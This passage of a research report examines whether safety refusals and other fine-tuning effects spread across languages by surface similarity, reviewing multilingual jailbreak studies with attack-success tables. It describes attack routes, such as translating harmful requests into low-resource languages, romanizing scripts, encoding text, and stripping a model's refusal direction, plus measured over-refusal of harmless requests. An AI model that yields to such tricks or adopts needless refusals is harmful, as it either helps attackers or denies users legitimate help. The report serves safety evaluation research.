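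Haj Ahmed and colleagues also ran a regression over all seven models. Accuracy before training explained 48% of the variation in gains. With this accuracy held constant, Semitic languages gained 8 points less than the others, and neither of two measures of script similarity to Arabic added much. Some of the correlation between earlier accuracy and gain is automatic, because the gain is the later score minus the earlier one.

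A second experiment further supports the format explanation. The original GPT-OSS-120B's average accuracy rose by 41 points, without any fine-tuning, when it could write out its reasoning before answering. The model evidently already had much of the ability to understand the passages, and the Arabic examples mainly taught it to answer with a digit. Of the rival predictors, shared task fits this result best, since it predicts gains in every language the model can already read.

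The evidence is limited to one task, with 100 questions per language. Every test prompt also began with an instruction in Arabic, so some of the gain may come from learning to follow that instruction. The other five models gained 2.3 points or less on average, so there was hardly any transfer to predict.

### Why the best measure depends on the task

Blaschke and colleagues used some of the same languages in each task, so their results show how much the best measure varies across tasks. They trained classifiers on mBERT's representations without fine-tuning mBERT itself. For comparison, they also trained topic classifiers whose only input was short sequences of characters. The correlations below are calculated across source languages for each target language, then averaged over targets.

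| Task | What the classifier received | Best measure | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | mBERT representations, characters and words | Syntactic similarity | 0.57 |
| Part-of-speech tagging | mBERT representations, characters and words | Syntactic similarity | 0.37 |
| Topic classification | Character sequences | Overlap of three-character sequences | 0.65 |
| Topic classification | Character sequences, all in Latin letters | Similarity of basic vocabulary | 0.61 |
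| Topic classification | mBERT representations | Shared characters | 0.27 |

Each result makes sense given what the model has to learn. A parser trained on Spanish learns that an adjective usually belongs to the noun before it, as in "casa grande". This rule gives the wrong answer for English, so similar word order directly helps a parser transfer. Syntax matters much less for topic classification, because a sentence about football keeps its topic when its words are reordered. A classifier that sees only characters can recognize the topic in a new language only if the spellings match, which is why overlap predicts its success so well.

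With mBERT's representations, the classifier can connect words with similar meanings but different spellings, as long as mBERT has learned both languages. Its average accuracy was 68% when mBERT's pretraining included both languages, 47% with only the target, 36% with only the source, and 33% with neither. So surface overlap is most informative for the models that have learned least about how languages correspond. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that rankings based on a model's internal representations beat rankings based on lexical and linguistic features, for both part-of-speech tagging and finding names.

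For scientific abstracts, the best predictor of transfer is how similar two collections are in their proportions of background, method and other sentence labels. Yamauchi and Katsurai found that this similarity still predicted better transfer in three of the four models after they controlled for performance in the source language. Their Chinese collection contains four background sentences out of 24,649 and their Russian one contains none, so a model trained on the Chinese abstracts has learned roughly the right mix of labels for the Russian ones. The mix may come from the journals in each database rather than from the languages.

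The 2026 review *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* reports that vocabulary overlap sometimes goes with better transfer and sometimes with worse, depending on the task. This counts against the third premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that spread falls with distance in much the same way for every behaviour. Results from a similar task can be a better guide than any distance. When Blaschke and colleagues chose sources for part-of-speech tagging by how well they had worked for parsing, they lost 2 points on average, compared with 10 when they chose by syntactic similarity. This is an unusually favourable case, because the two tasks shared trained models apart from the final layers.

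The second premise, that spread falls as distance grows, has moderate support for grammatical tasks and little for tasks that depend on meaning. Even for parsing, a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between sources, so many pairs will depart from the trend. Refusal training is more like the tasks involving topics, word senses and reading comprehension, because whether a request is harmful depends far more on its meaning than on its word order. The results for those tasks give little reason to expect spread to decline steadily with distance.

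## Refusal training in one language, tested in others

Krasnodębska and colleagues measured how refusals spread among 12 European languages. They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B from which other developers had removed the tendency to refuse. The removal method takes the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions, then deletes that direction from the model's computation. The altered model gave harmful answers to between 26% (German) and 79% (Polish) of harmful requests. The ordinary model would have been a poor starting point because it gave harmful answers to only 0.6% of harmful requests in English, which leaves almost nothing for English training to change.

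They then used DPO to train 12 copies of the altered model, each on 2,889 examples in a single language, and tested every copy in all 12 languages. Each test set has 1,400 requests, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm, such as violent crime, hate and election fraud. The training sets have the same mix of harms in every language, so the copies differ mainly in training language.

The table shows ASR in percent for seven of the languages. Krasnodębska and colleagues report the individual figures. The averages and the calculations that follow are this report's own, based on their full matrix.

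| Trained in | English | French | Italian | Polish | Czech | Lithuanian | Latvian | Mean of the 11 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 4.29 | 2.86 | 2.04 | 2.41 | 3.41 | 6.16 | 2.7 |
| French | 1.14 | 1.14 | 13.36 | 2.26 | 1.85 | 6.09 | 7.30 | 3.7 |
| Italian | 3.71 | 8.00 | 4.71 | 9.00 | 7.56 | 8.61 | 25.75 | 11.4 |
| Polish | 12.00 | 6.29 | 7.21 | 3.43 | 5.60 | 14.71 | 19.64 | 8.6 |
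| Czech | 10.50 | 6.50 | 15.50 | 3.88 | 1.24 | 16.11 | 18.82 | 8.9 |
| Lithuanian | 26.57 | 8.79 | 14.14 | 20.32 | 15.11 | 4.96 | 13.79 | 16.0 |
| Latvian | 35.00 | 12.29 | 18.07 | 33.00 | 23.89 | 18.04 | 8.07 | 22.0 |
| Mean after training in the 11 other languages | 12.8 | 7.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 14.0 | 17.6 | 10.3 |
| Before training | 74.71 | 49.71 | 64.32 | 78.96 | 58.79 | 41.93 | 53.89 | |

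### Spread depends mostly on the training language

Training in English leaves an ASR of 6.16% in Latvian, but training in Latvian leaves 35% in English. A symmetric distance between the languages can't predict this difference. Some of the gap arises because the untrained model was more harmful in English than in Latvian. But English training removed 89% of the harmful answers in Latvian, while Latvian training removed only 53% of those in English.

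The best forecast such a distance can give for a pair is the average of the two directions. Even a distance that predicted this average perfectly for every pair would fail to explain about a quarter of the variance across the 132 off-diagonal cells. More than half of that unexplained variance would come from the 11 pairs that include English. In the other pairs, the two directions are often close. For example, Spanish training leaves 23.75% in Latvian, and Latvian training leaves 26.07% in Spanish.

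The training language affects ASR more than the test language does. ASR in the other 11 languages averages 2.7% after English training and 22% after Latvian training. The training language alone accounts for about 46% of the variance between cells, and the test language alone for about 17%.

For every target language in this matrix, the best training language among the other 11 was English or French. Under the surface-similarity hypothesis, the best choice should be a language that looks like the target. Lithuanian is Latvian's only close relative among the 12, yet training in it left an ASR of 13.79% in Latvian, more than twice the 6.16% left by training in English. Lithuanian still ranked third of 11, so being related may have helped. Comparisons within one target language's column are the most reliable in the matrix, because every copy of the model had the same ASR in that language before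 training.

English training worked better than training in the target language for seven of the 11 other languages. In Portuguese, for instance, it left an ASR of 0.36%, compared with 4.86% after Portuguese training. If spread fell steadily with distance, training in the target language, where the distance is zero, should have had the largest effect. This counts against the second premise of the hypothesis, at least for refusals.

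### Why some languages are better to train in

Resource level only partly explains why English does so well in the matrix and Latvian so badly. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that several earlier papers identify uneven pretraining data as the main obstacle to transferring safety training. But Krasnodębska and colleagues class Polish and Czech as low-resource, and training in either language left a lower average ASR elsewhere than training in Italian (11.4%) or Portuguese (12.1%). English also has the third-highest average ASR as a test language, after Latvian and Lithuanian, although the model's training data contained more English than any other language.

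Some copies may have learned refusal less well than others. The copy trained in Latvian still answered 8% of Latvian requests harmfully, the highest rate for any copy tested in its own training language. But the Spanish and Slovenian copies learned refusal well in their own languages, with ASRs of 0.79% and 1.57%, and still averaged 8.9% and 11.6% in the other languages.

The quality of the examples doesn't seem to explain the differences either. A researcher audited 100 examples per language, using machine translations into English. In both French and Latvian, the dispreferred answer was dangerous in only 63 of the 100, so the model often had a weak contrast to learn from. Yet French was the second-best training language and Latvian was the worst.

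The way the developers removed refusals may also favour English. They deleted one direction from a safety-trained model, so the model may have kept other parts of what it had learned. If most of that safety training was in English, English examples may restore refusals the model had already learned, while Latvian examples have to teach them from scratch. A model that had never learned to refuse would be a better test, but Krasnodębska and colleagues didn't include one.

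Transfer between languages is also unequal in ordinary fine-tuning. *Donors and Recipients* (2025) scores each language separately as a source and as a target. It also finds that languages with similar syntax tend to help each other more, so distance can matter even when some languages are better sources than others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that refusal directions, covered in a later section, also transfer unequally.

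### How much relatedness adds

Relatedness could still help to explain what remains after accounting for the training and test languages. A simple way to check is to predict each cell from its row and column averages:

predicted ASR(A→B) = mean of row A + mean of column B − mean of all off-diagonal cells

For Lithuanian training and Latvian testing, the formula predicts an ASR of 16.0 + 17.6 − 10.3 = 23.3%. The measured ASR was 13.8%, about 9.5 points lower than expected from the two languages' averages. The formula uses the complete matrix, including the cell it predicts, so it separates the different effects but isn't a forecast.

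| Trained in → tested in | Predicted ASR | Measured ASR | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuanian → Latvian | 23.3 | 13.8 | −9.5 |
| Latvian → Lithuanian | 25.7 | 18.0 | −7.6 |
| Portuguese → Spanish | 10.2 | 2.1 | −8.2 |
| Spanish → Portuguese | 5.6 | 1.9 | −3.7 |
| Czech → Polish | 8.6 | 3.9 | −4.7 |
| Polish → Czech | 6.1 | 5.6 | −0.5 |
| Slovak → Slovenian | 11.3 | 17.1 | +5.8 |
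| French → Italian | 3.8 | 13.4 | +9.5 |
| Italian → French | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that safety transfers better between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. The calculation supports this in both directions for Portuguese and Spanish, but in only one direction for Polish and Czech. French and Italian are also closely related, yet training in French did much worse in Italian than expected from the averages.

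In the 28 cells of the matrix where both languages belong to the same branch (Germanic, Romance, Slavic or Baltic), ASR is about 1.6 points lower than predicted on average, and it is lower in 20 of the 28. This effect is small compared with the formula's typical error of about 4 points. Whether two languages share a branch explains only about 4% of the variance that the formula leaves unexplained. Some pairs from different branches also miss their predictions by a wide margin. Latvian training worked 8 points better than predicted in German, and Italian training worked 13 points worse than predicted in Slovak.

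The Slovak results are particularly hard to explain with any distance measure. Czech and Slovak speakers can largely understand each other, so both languages should be about equally far from Italian. Yet Italian training left an ASR of 7.56% in Czech and 25.32% in Slovak. Portuguese training produced nearly the same split, whereas French training left 1.9% in both.

Adding averages can give impossible results, such as a predicted ASR of −0.7% for English training tested in French. A formula that worked with proportions would avoid this and might rank the pairs differently. With 1,400 requests per cell, the choice of requests adds an uncertainty of about two percentage points either way at an ASR of 20%. The variation between training runs is unknown because each language had only one. All 12 languages use the Latin alphabet, so the matrix contains no evidence about changes of script.

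### Replies in the wrong language

A model with a low ASR may also reply less often in the user's language. Before training, the altered 8B model answered 74% of Slovak requests in Slovak. After English training, its ASR in Slovak had fallen to 3.63%, but it answered just 23% of requests in Slovak. The share fell from 88% to 45% in German and from 82% to 53% in Latvian. Many of the other replies were probably refusals in English. The trained model is safer, but it hasn't learned to refuse in Slovak, and a Slovak speaker may not understand its answer.

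This habit might contribute to the difference between English and Latvian. A model trained on English refusals can answer a Latvian request with an English refusal. The copy trained in Latvian answered English requests in English 99.9% of the time, so it had to refuse in a language in which it had seen no examples. But switching languages doesn't guarantee safety. The same copy answered only 19% of Polish requests in Polish, and its ASR on Polish requests was still 33%.

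The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama is a cleaner test, because after English training it still answered in the language of the question at least 99% of the time. Its average ASR over the 12 languages fell from 68% to 5.1%. It averaged 1.2% in the six high-resource languages and 9.1% in the six low-resource ones, where the smaller model averaged 3.3%. One possible reason the larger model was less safe in the low-resource languages is that it didn't fall back on English refusals.

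The 70B model's ASR also varied widely among the four Slavic languages, from 2.1% in Polish and 3.2% in Czech to 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Czech and Slovak are unlikely to differ that much on any measure of surface distance from English.

Training the 70B model on all 12 languages reduced the average ASR to 0.5%. This model was trained on 12 times as many examples as the English-only one, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the additional languages. The 8B model did slightly worse with all 12 languages (3.5%) than with English alone (2.5%), although the paper's text describes the 12-language set as best for both sizes. The support for the claim that English-only training is insufficient therefore comes mainly from the 70B model.

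### English can be the weakest language

In 2023, Yong and colleagues got harmful answers from GPT-4 with a 79% success rate by translating requests into low-resource languages, compared with less than 15% for high-resource ones (recounted in Lemofouet et al.). Newer models don't all follow this pattern, though a developer who tests only in English might assume that results for other languages will be somewhat worse.

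Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built MSafeTemp, a test of harmful requests in 60 languages. Language models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the researchers first replaced the harmful words in each English request with placeholders. They then had a model translate the template and fill the placeholders with harmful terms in the target language. They used other models to check that the result was still harmful and read naturally.

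Olmo 3.1 32B, an open model, answered none of the 200 original English requests harmfully, but its ASR on the translated ones was 13.7%. Llama 3.3 70B had a higher ASR in English (13.0%) than in translation (5.3%), as did Gemma 4 31B (6.5% and 4.2%). Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-OSS-20B stayed at or below 0.5% on both.

The result for Llama is less certain than the one for Olmo. On a second set of requests, Llama's ASR was 6.7% in English and 5.6% in translation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Olmo's rose on that set too, from 2.8% to 10.7%. Neuwinger and colleagues also filled the placeholders in the translated requests with new terms, so language is not the only difference from the originals. In a separate comparison, they kept the language and template wording fixed and replaced generic terms with local ones, such as the name of a local extremist group. The two versions succeeded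 about equally often, but of the harmful behaviours that at least one version obtained, fewer than half were obtained by both. A language's average ASR can therefore stay the same even when different requests succeed.

The smaller Olmo 3 7B doesn't become steadily less safe as languages get further from English. Its ASR rose from 1.3% in English to 8.5% in French, 13.2% in German, 35.0% in Slovak and 38.6% in Korean, which could reflect distance or resource level. But it was only 10.2% in Chinese, which has little surface similarity to English but a lot of text online, and the lowest rates outside English were in Welsh (4.1%), Armenian (5.4%) and Amharic (5.8%). The model is probably too weak in these three languages to give a useful harmful answer. If so, the danger is greatest in languages where the model is competent but its refusals are unreliable, and a measure of distance alone can't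 identify those languages.

### Training in 44 languages and testing in 16 others

Neuwinger and colleagues also used their data for safety training. They fine-tuned models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages, mixed with ordinary instruction data, and then applied DPO. This training is much broader than a narrow fine-tune in one language, so we can't tell from it which language helped which. But the 60-language test includes 16 languages left out of the safety training, so we can see whether refusals spread to them. The table gives average ASR on translated requests, excluding English.

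| Model | 43 training languages, before | After | 16 held-out languages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.2% | 1.1% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3% | 2.8% | 15.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 2.0% | 16.0% | 2.1% |

After training, the ASR was at most 1.2 points higher in the held-out languages than in the training languages. In Apertus, most of this gap comes from two African languages, Zulu (9.7%) and Hausa (6.9%). Without them, the held-out average would be 1.4%. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a similarly low ASR of 1.16% on a multilingual test for Gemma 2 9B after safety training only on high-resource languages.

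These small gaps are partly compatible with the surface-similarity hypothesis, because many held-out languages have close relatives in the training set, such as Croatian and Serbian for Bosnian and Portuguese for Galician. Languages without close relatives are more informative. Basque is related to no other living language, yet Apertus's ASR in Basque fell from 13.7% to 1.7%. It fell to 1.3% in Georgian and 1.1% in Armenian, although no training language uses either alphabet. In Zulu, which is related to the training language Swahili, it fell only from 12.4% to 9.7%. In this model, resemblance to a training language is a poor guide to which held-out languages will benefit.

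Training on a language didn't always lower the ASR in that language. Amharic was one of the 44 training languages, but Olmo's ASR in Amharic rose from 5.8% to 23.1%. The training also included harmless answers in Amharic, so it may have made the model better at answering in Amharic without making it refuse reliably. This would fit with the ASR having been low before training because the model understood Amharic poorly, but Neuwinger and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

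A model can also lower its ASR by refusing more of everything. Neuwinger and colleagues measured this with harmless requests that differ from harmful ones only in the terms in the placeholders. The share that Olmo refused outside English rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, so some of its improvement in safety came with a loss of usefulness. Llama's share rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%, and Apertus's fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. These figures may be too high, because human reviewers agreed that a supposedly harmless request was harmless only 65% of the time. All three models also lost accuracy on a school mathematics test, with Llama falling from 84.0% to 68.5%.

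The ASR figures depend on the model used as judge, which was stricter than two alternatives that Neuwinger and colleagues tried on 5,000 responses. ASR still fell by a large amount for Apertus and Llama under both alternatives. The overall improvement is therefore more certain than the exact percentage for any one language.

### Harmless fine-tuning erodes refusals unevenly

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals when the examples have nothing to do with safety. For *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and answers in English with the help of a language model and translated them into eight other languages. They fine-tuned six small models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on each language separately, using low-rank adapters and repeating each run three times. They then measured compliance, the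 share of 440 harmful requests that a model went along with.

The examples were meant to have the same content in every language, so this is another test of how much the training language matters. The table shows compliance with English requests for the smallest model in each family, before and after fine-tuning in three of the languages.

| Model | Before | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
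|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

In all three models, fine-tuning on Hindi examples changed compliance with English requests more than fine-tuning on English examples did. If generalization weakened with surface distance, the English examples should have had the largest effect. Compliance rose in Gemma and Llama but fell in Qwen. Hawkins and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning made Qwen worse overall, because it also complied with fewer harmless requests afterward. They chose Hindi partly because it had produced the highest English compliance in Gemma, so the Gemma result alone would be weak evidence.

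A gentler fine-tuning setting produced smaller changes in Gemma and Llama, but training in Hindi still had the largest effect on English requests in all three models. In Gemma, Hindi's lead over English shrank to 0.7 percentage points (44.8% compared with 44.1%).

Testing only in English can miss the damage from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the larger Gemma 3 4B in English hardly changed its compliance with harmful requests in English, and fine-tuning it in other languages generally lowered that compliance. But after fine-tuning in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before.

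When Hawkins and colleagues tested each model in the language of its fine-tuning, compliance rose more in high-resource languages, the opposite of the usual worry about low-resource ones. The rank correlation between resource level and the rise in compliance was 0.84 for Llama 3.2 1B and 0.70 for Gemma 3 1B. It was weaker and not statistically significant in the other four models, and no model showed a significant relationship when tested in English. Each correlation is based on only nine languages. One of them was Irish, where 17% of the sampled translations in the training data were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language.

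Larger models may behave differently. Hawkins and colleagues ran a smaller check on three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using only English and Hindi. Fine-tuning again made Llama 3.1 8B more compliant with harmful English requests, but this time English examples had a larger effect than Hindi ones, as the surface-similarity hypothesis predicts.

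## The same request in another script or encoding

Languages differ in more than appearance, so a more direct test of the surface-similarity hypothesis is to change only the script or encoding of a request. For example, Hindi written in Latin letters is still Hindi, so a model that refuses a request in one script ought to refuse it in the other.

These tests mostly use released models, whose developers rarely disclose how much safety training they did in each language or script. Researchers also usually lack a version of the model from before that training, so they compare how often one model refuses different forms of the same request.

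### Competence and coverage

A model gives a harmful answer only if it understands the form of the request (competence) and its safety training doesn't take effect on that form (a lack of coverage). *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) introduced the name "mismatched generalization" for competence without coverage. Pretraining text is far more varied than safety-training data, so a model can learn to follow instructions in forms in which it never learned to refuse. The paper's experiments used GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, which are long out of date, but its argument still applies. It implies that a more capable model may be at greater risk, because it can read more forms, unless its developers widen the safety training to match.

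Suppose a model understands a share u of the harmful requests in a given form and refuses a share c of those it understands. Suppose it also helps with the others it understands and gives a useless reply to any it doesn't. It then refuses uc of all the requests, answers u(1 − c) harmfully, and gives useless replies to 1 − u. The table uses invented numbers to apply this to five forms that look less and less like ordinary English.

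| Form | Understood (u) | Coverage (c) | Refused | Harmful answer | Useless reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 100% | 98% | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Slightly different | 95% | 80% | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Quite different | 80% | 40% | 32% | 48% | 20% |
| Very different | 40% | 15% | 6% | 34% | 60% |
| Nearly unreadable | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

Competence and coverage both fall at every step, but harmful answers rise from 2% to 48% and then fall to 10%. An intermediate form is therefore the most dangerous, and the low ASR of the most distant form doesn't mean that refusals spread that far.

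These numbers are consistent with the second premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis, that spread falls as distance grows. Without safety training, this model would have answered every request it understood, so the training reduced harmful answers by 98, 76, 32, 6 and 0 percentage points, a steady fall with distance. But people testing a released model can observe only the harm that remains, which doesn't change steadily with distance.

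The results also depend on the scoring rule. A study that counted every reply other than a refusal as a successful attack would report success rates of 2%, 24%, 68%, 94% and 100% for the same model, and would not show the fall in harm.

### Refusals in 18 languages

*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) tested three models from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, on 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Each request had four versions per language, including a plain translation and one in a different script. The study grouped the languages into four tiers by resource level.

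Refusals dropped sharply between the second tier (Arabic, Russian, Korean and Japanese) and the third (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), after little or no decline between the first two. Llama's figure fell from 75% to 31%, Qwen's from 88% to 50% and Aya's from 75% to 31%. These seem to be shares of language-and-version combinations in which the model mostly refused, not shares of requests, because every figure fits a count out of the 16 or 20 combinations in a tier. Sorting combinations into groups this way can exaggerate a drop, since a small change in the refusal rate can move a combination from one group to the other. However, Ifebi and colleagues report that very few combinations fell in between, which is some evidence that the change is abrupt.

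In this benchmark, script and resource level predict opposite results. All four second-tier languages use non-Latin scripts, and all five fourth-tier languages (Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese) use Latin letters. If refusals spread to languages that look like English, models should refuse more often in the fourth tier than in the second. But Llama's attack success rate on plain translations was 100% in Yoruba, 98% in Scottish Gaelic and 97% in Zulu.

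Compliance with harmful requests can also differ greatly between languages that share a script. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* reports that Qwen2.5 14B complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, but 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik, which all use Cyrillic. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, which has far more text online, so the model may have learned more that applies to Belarusian.

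The highest attack success rates in *Minionese* probably overstate the danger. Ifebi and colleagues count any reply as a successful attack unless it is a refusal, garbled or in the wrong language, so a fluent answer to the wrong question still counts. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested whether models could write English summaries of harmful requests. The same Llama model could do this for only 18.5% of requests in Igbo, another low-resource Nigerian language. If it understands Yoruba about as badly, many of its "successful" answers in Yoruba would have been useless to an attacker.

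### Changing only the script

Romanization, or writing a text in Latin letters, is a better test of script because the language stays the same. In *Minionese*, it nearly eliminated refusals in several widely used languages. Llama's attack success rate in Hindi was 15% in the native script and 99% in Latin letters, and Aya's in Korean rose from 14% to 98%. Romanized text is closer to English in script, so a forecast based on script distance would have been for stronger refusals.

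The script-changed versions had an ASR near zero for languages that already use Latin letters and for the lowest-resource languages. This result is hard to interpret. Yoruba already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanization should change little beyond accents, yet Qwen's ASR fell from 75% to 0%. Ifebi and colleagues also report that Aya complied in 95% of the fourth-tier combinations, which doesn't fit with near-zero rates for the script-changed versions. Russian is an exception to the script pattern, because Qwen refused romanized Russian more often than English. The large effects in Hindi and Korean are more believable, partly because a separate study of newer models found an effect in the same direction.

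In that study, Nawal and colleagues gave models a harmful request together with a web address and recorded whether they fetched the page. Four commercial models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1) fetched it for 39% of harmful requests in English, on average. The rate for Hindi was 43% in the native script and 70% in Latin letters, and for Chinese it was 44% and 74%. Gemini's rate rose by only about 7 points in each language, while Haiku's rose by 57 points in Chinese. Fetching the page shows that the model didn't decline at the first opportunity, but it isn't itself a harmful answer.

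Tokenization is not an obvious explanation. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) compares native and romanized text in 12 South Asian languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the two need about the same number of tokens in most of the languages. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, romanized text needs only 28% to 75% as many tokens as native script. So in tokens per word, romanized text is usually no further from English than native script is, and is sometimes much closer.

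A better explanation for the weaker refusals would be that models can read a form of text that their safety training rarely covered. People often type Hindi in Latin letters online, so models have probably learned to read it, but safety examples written that way may be rare. Nawal and colleagues measured understanding only for ordinary translations, so their results don't confirm this.

In *IndicJR* (2026), Pattnayak and Chowdhuri found the opposite effect. Across 12 models and 12 South Asian languages, romanization lowered measured attack success from 75.5% to 41.6%, and mixing native and romanized text lowered it to 48.8%. But the tasks were harmless, and the models had to state in a fixed format whether they would comply, refuse or abstain. Without the format, they complied with nearly everything, so the refusals mostly came from the format and are weak evidence about harm. An answer that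 broke the format counted as abstaining, so a model confused by romanized text could score as safer. *Minionese* would count the same confusion as a successful attack, so the two studies may disagree partly because they score misunderstanding differently.

Nawal and colleagues also tried the reverse change, translating requests back into English before the model saw them. The four commercial models then fetched the page for 50% of Igbo requests, down from 73%, closing about two thirds of the gap with English. The share for Swahili fell from 55% to 43%, but for Chinese it stayed about the same, at 44% and 46%. So the form of the request accounts for much of the gap with English in Igbo and Swahili. The rest may come from changes in wording, since translating a sentence into another language and back rarely reproduces it exactly.

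### When low harm reflects failure to engage

In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested harmful requests in English and seven African languages. They classified each reply as harmful, refused or deflected. A deflected reply neither helps nor refuses, often because the model has misunderstood the request. These categories correspond roughly to the three outcomes in the invented example.

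On average, the share of harmful replies (the attack success rate, or ASR) was almost the same in English (15.8%) and the African languages (17.2%). But refusals fell from 78.1% to 62.7%, while deflections rose from 6.1% to 20.1%. ASR alone would therefore suggest that refusal carried over from English almost perfectly.

The averages include models as old as GPT-3.5. More recent models vary:

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African languages | Deflected, English | Deflected, African languages |
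|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 8.4% | 12.6% |

Gemini deflected more than a fifth of requests even in English, which it surely understands, so deflection can't always mean misunderstanding. The labels are also unreliable, because the language model that assigned them agreed with the majority of human raters only 65% of the time, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili.

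Human ratings are available for a smaller set of 50 requests in six languages, answered by five models: GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 3, Grok 4 and DeepSeek 3.2. The table orders the languages by how often the models deflected.

| Language | Refused | Harmful | Deflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
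| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

Harmful replies rise and then fall as deflection increases, much as in the invented example. Amharic has the lowest rates of both harmful replies and refusals, so its low rate of harmful replies is not evidence that safety training works in Amharic.

Amharic is the only one of these languages that doesn't use Latin letters. Akinode and colleagues place it at about the same resource level as Hausa, so they suspect that its script, which tokenizers split inefficiently, makes it harder for models to understand. The human ratings are consistent with this. Among replies that were either refusals or harmful, 41% were refusals in Amharic and 47% in Hausa, a small difference compared with the 54-point gap in deflection. Script may therefore matter here mainly because it affects how well models understand the language. But with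 only one non-Latin language, the effect of script can't be separated from that of other features particular to Amharic.

If poor understanding is keeping harm low, better understanding could make a model more dangerous. This may have happened with Grok. On Amharic requests about local African situations, Grok 3 deflected 50% and answered 13% harmfully, while the newer Grok 4.3 deflected 27% and answered 18% harmfully. Mixing English with an African language in prompts also reduced deflection, but harmful replies fell in some cases and rose in others.

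The subject of a request can matter more than its language. Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 2% of one set of requests in English and about 4% after translation into the African languages. On a second set, about African situations, the rates were 20% in English and about 12% in the African languages. The second set is harder by design, because Akinode and colleagues removed requests that GPT-5.2 easily refused. Even so, a measure of distance between languages couldn't have predicted that the model would do worse in English on that set.

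Nawal and colleagues tested competence more directly by comparing what each model understood with how it answered. The table shows harmful answers among requests for which a model had fetched the page, which was always in English.

| Models | Measure | English | Chinese and Hindi | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models, 3 to 14 billion parameters | Understood | 99% | 88% | 32% |
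| | Harmful answers | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| Four commercial models | Understood | 100% | 98% | 88% |
| | Harmful answers | 47% | 67% | 61% |

The small open models gave fewer harmful answers as they understood fewer requests. When Nawal and colleagues left out requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the rate of harmful answers in the lower-resource languages stayed about level on requests these models had understood (68% in English and 71% in translation), but fell from 64% to 54% on those they hadn't. The commercial models understood most requests in every language, and their rate of harmful answers rose and then fell slightly.

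The commercial models also became more harmful on requests they had failed to summarize, so competence can't fully explain their behavior. The pages they fetched contained harmful help, which a model could pass on without fully understanding the question.

Coverage can depend on the task as well as the language. In the 60-language test by Neuwinger and colleagues, Qwen3.5 27B gave almost no harmful answers and refused only 3.5% of closely matched harmless requests. When Nawal and colleagues gave it web pages to fetch, it answered about 11% of harmful requests in English and 24% in Chinese. Their test includes copyright requests, which Neuwinger and colleagues left out, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But they suggest that a model can refuse nearly all harmful requests when asked directly in many languages, and still answer some when it uses tools.

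### Encoded text

In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested five models from 2024 on encoded text and concluded that the models could decode only encodings that occur in pretraining text. A model may therefore be able to read one encoding but not another, even when both have the same surface distance from English.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 71% of harmless encoded texts exactly but only 46% of harmful encoded requests, while GPT-4o decoded 48% of the harmless texts and 42% of the harmful requests. Maskey and colleagues attribute the difference to refusals, although the harmful and harmless texts also differed in subject and style. If they are right, refusals learned in safety training can spread to text that shares almost no tokens with ordinary English, at least when the model can read it.

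## Facts edited in one language, tested in others

Refusal training changes a general disposition by teaching much the same response to many kinds of request, whereas a knowledge edit changes the answer to one question. The third premise of the surface-similarity hypothesis is that a fine-tune's effects weaken with surface distance in the same way whatever it teaches. If that is right, a fact corrected in English should carry over to other languages about as well as English refusals do.

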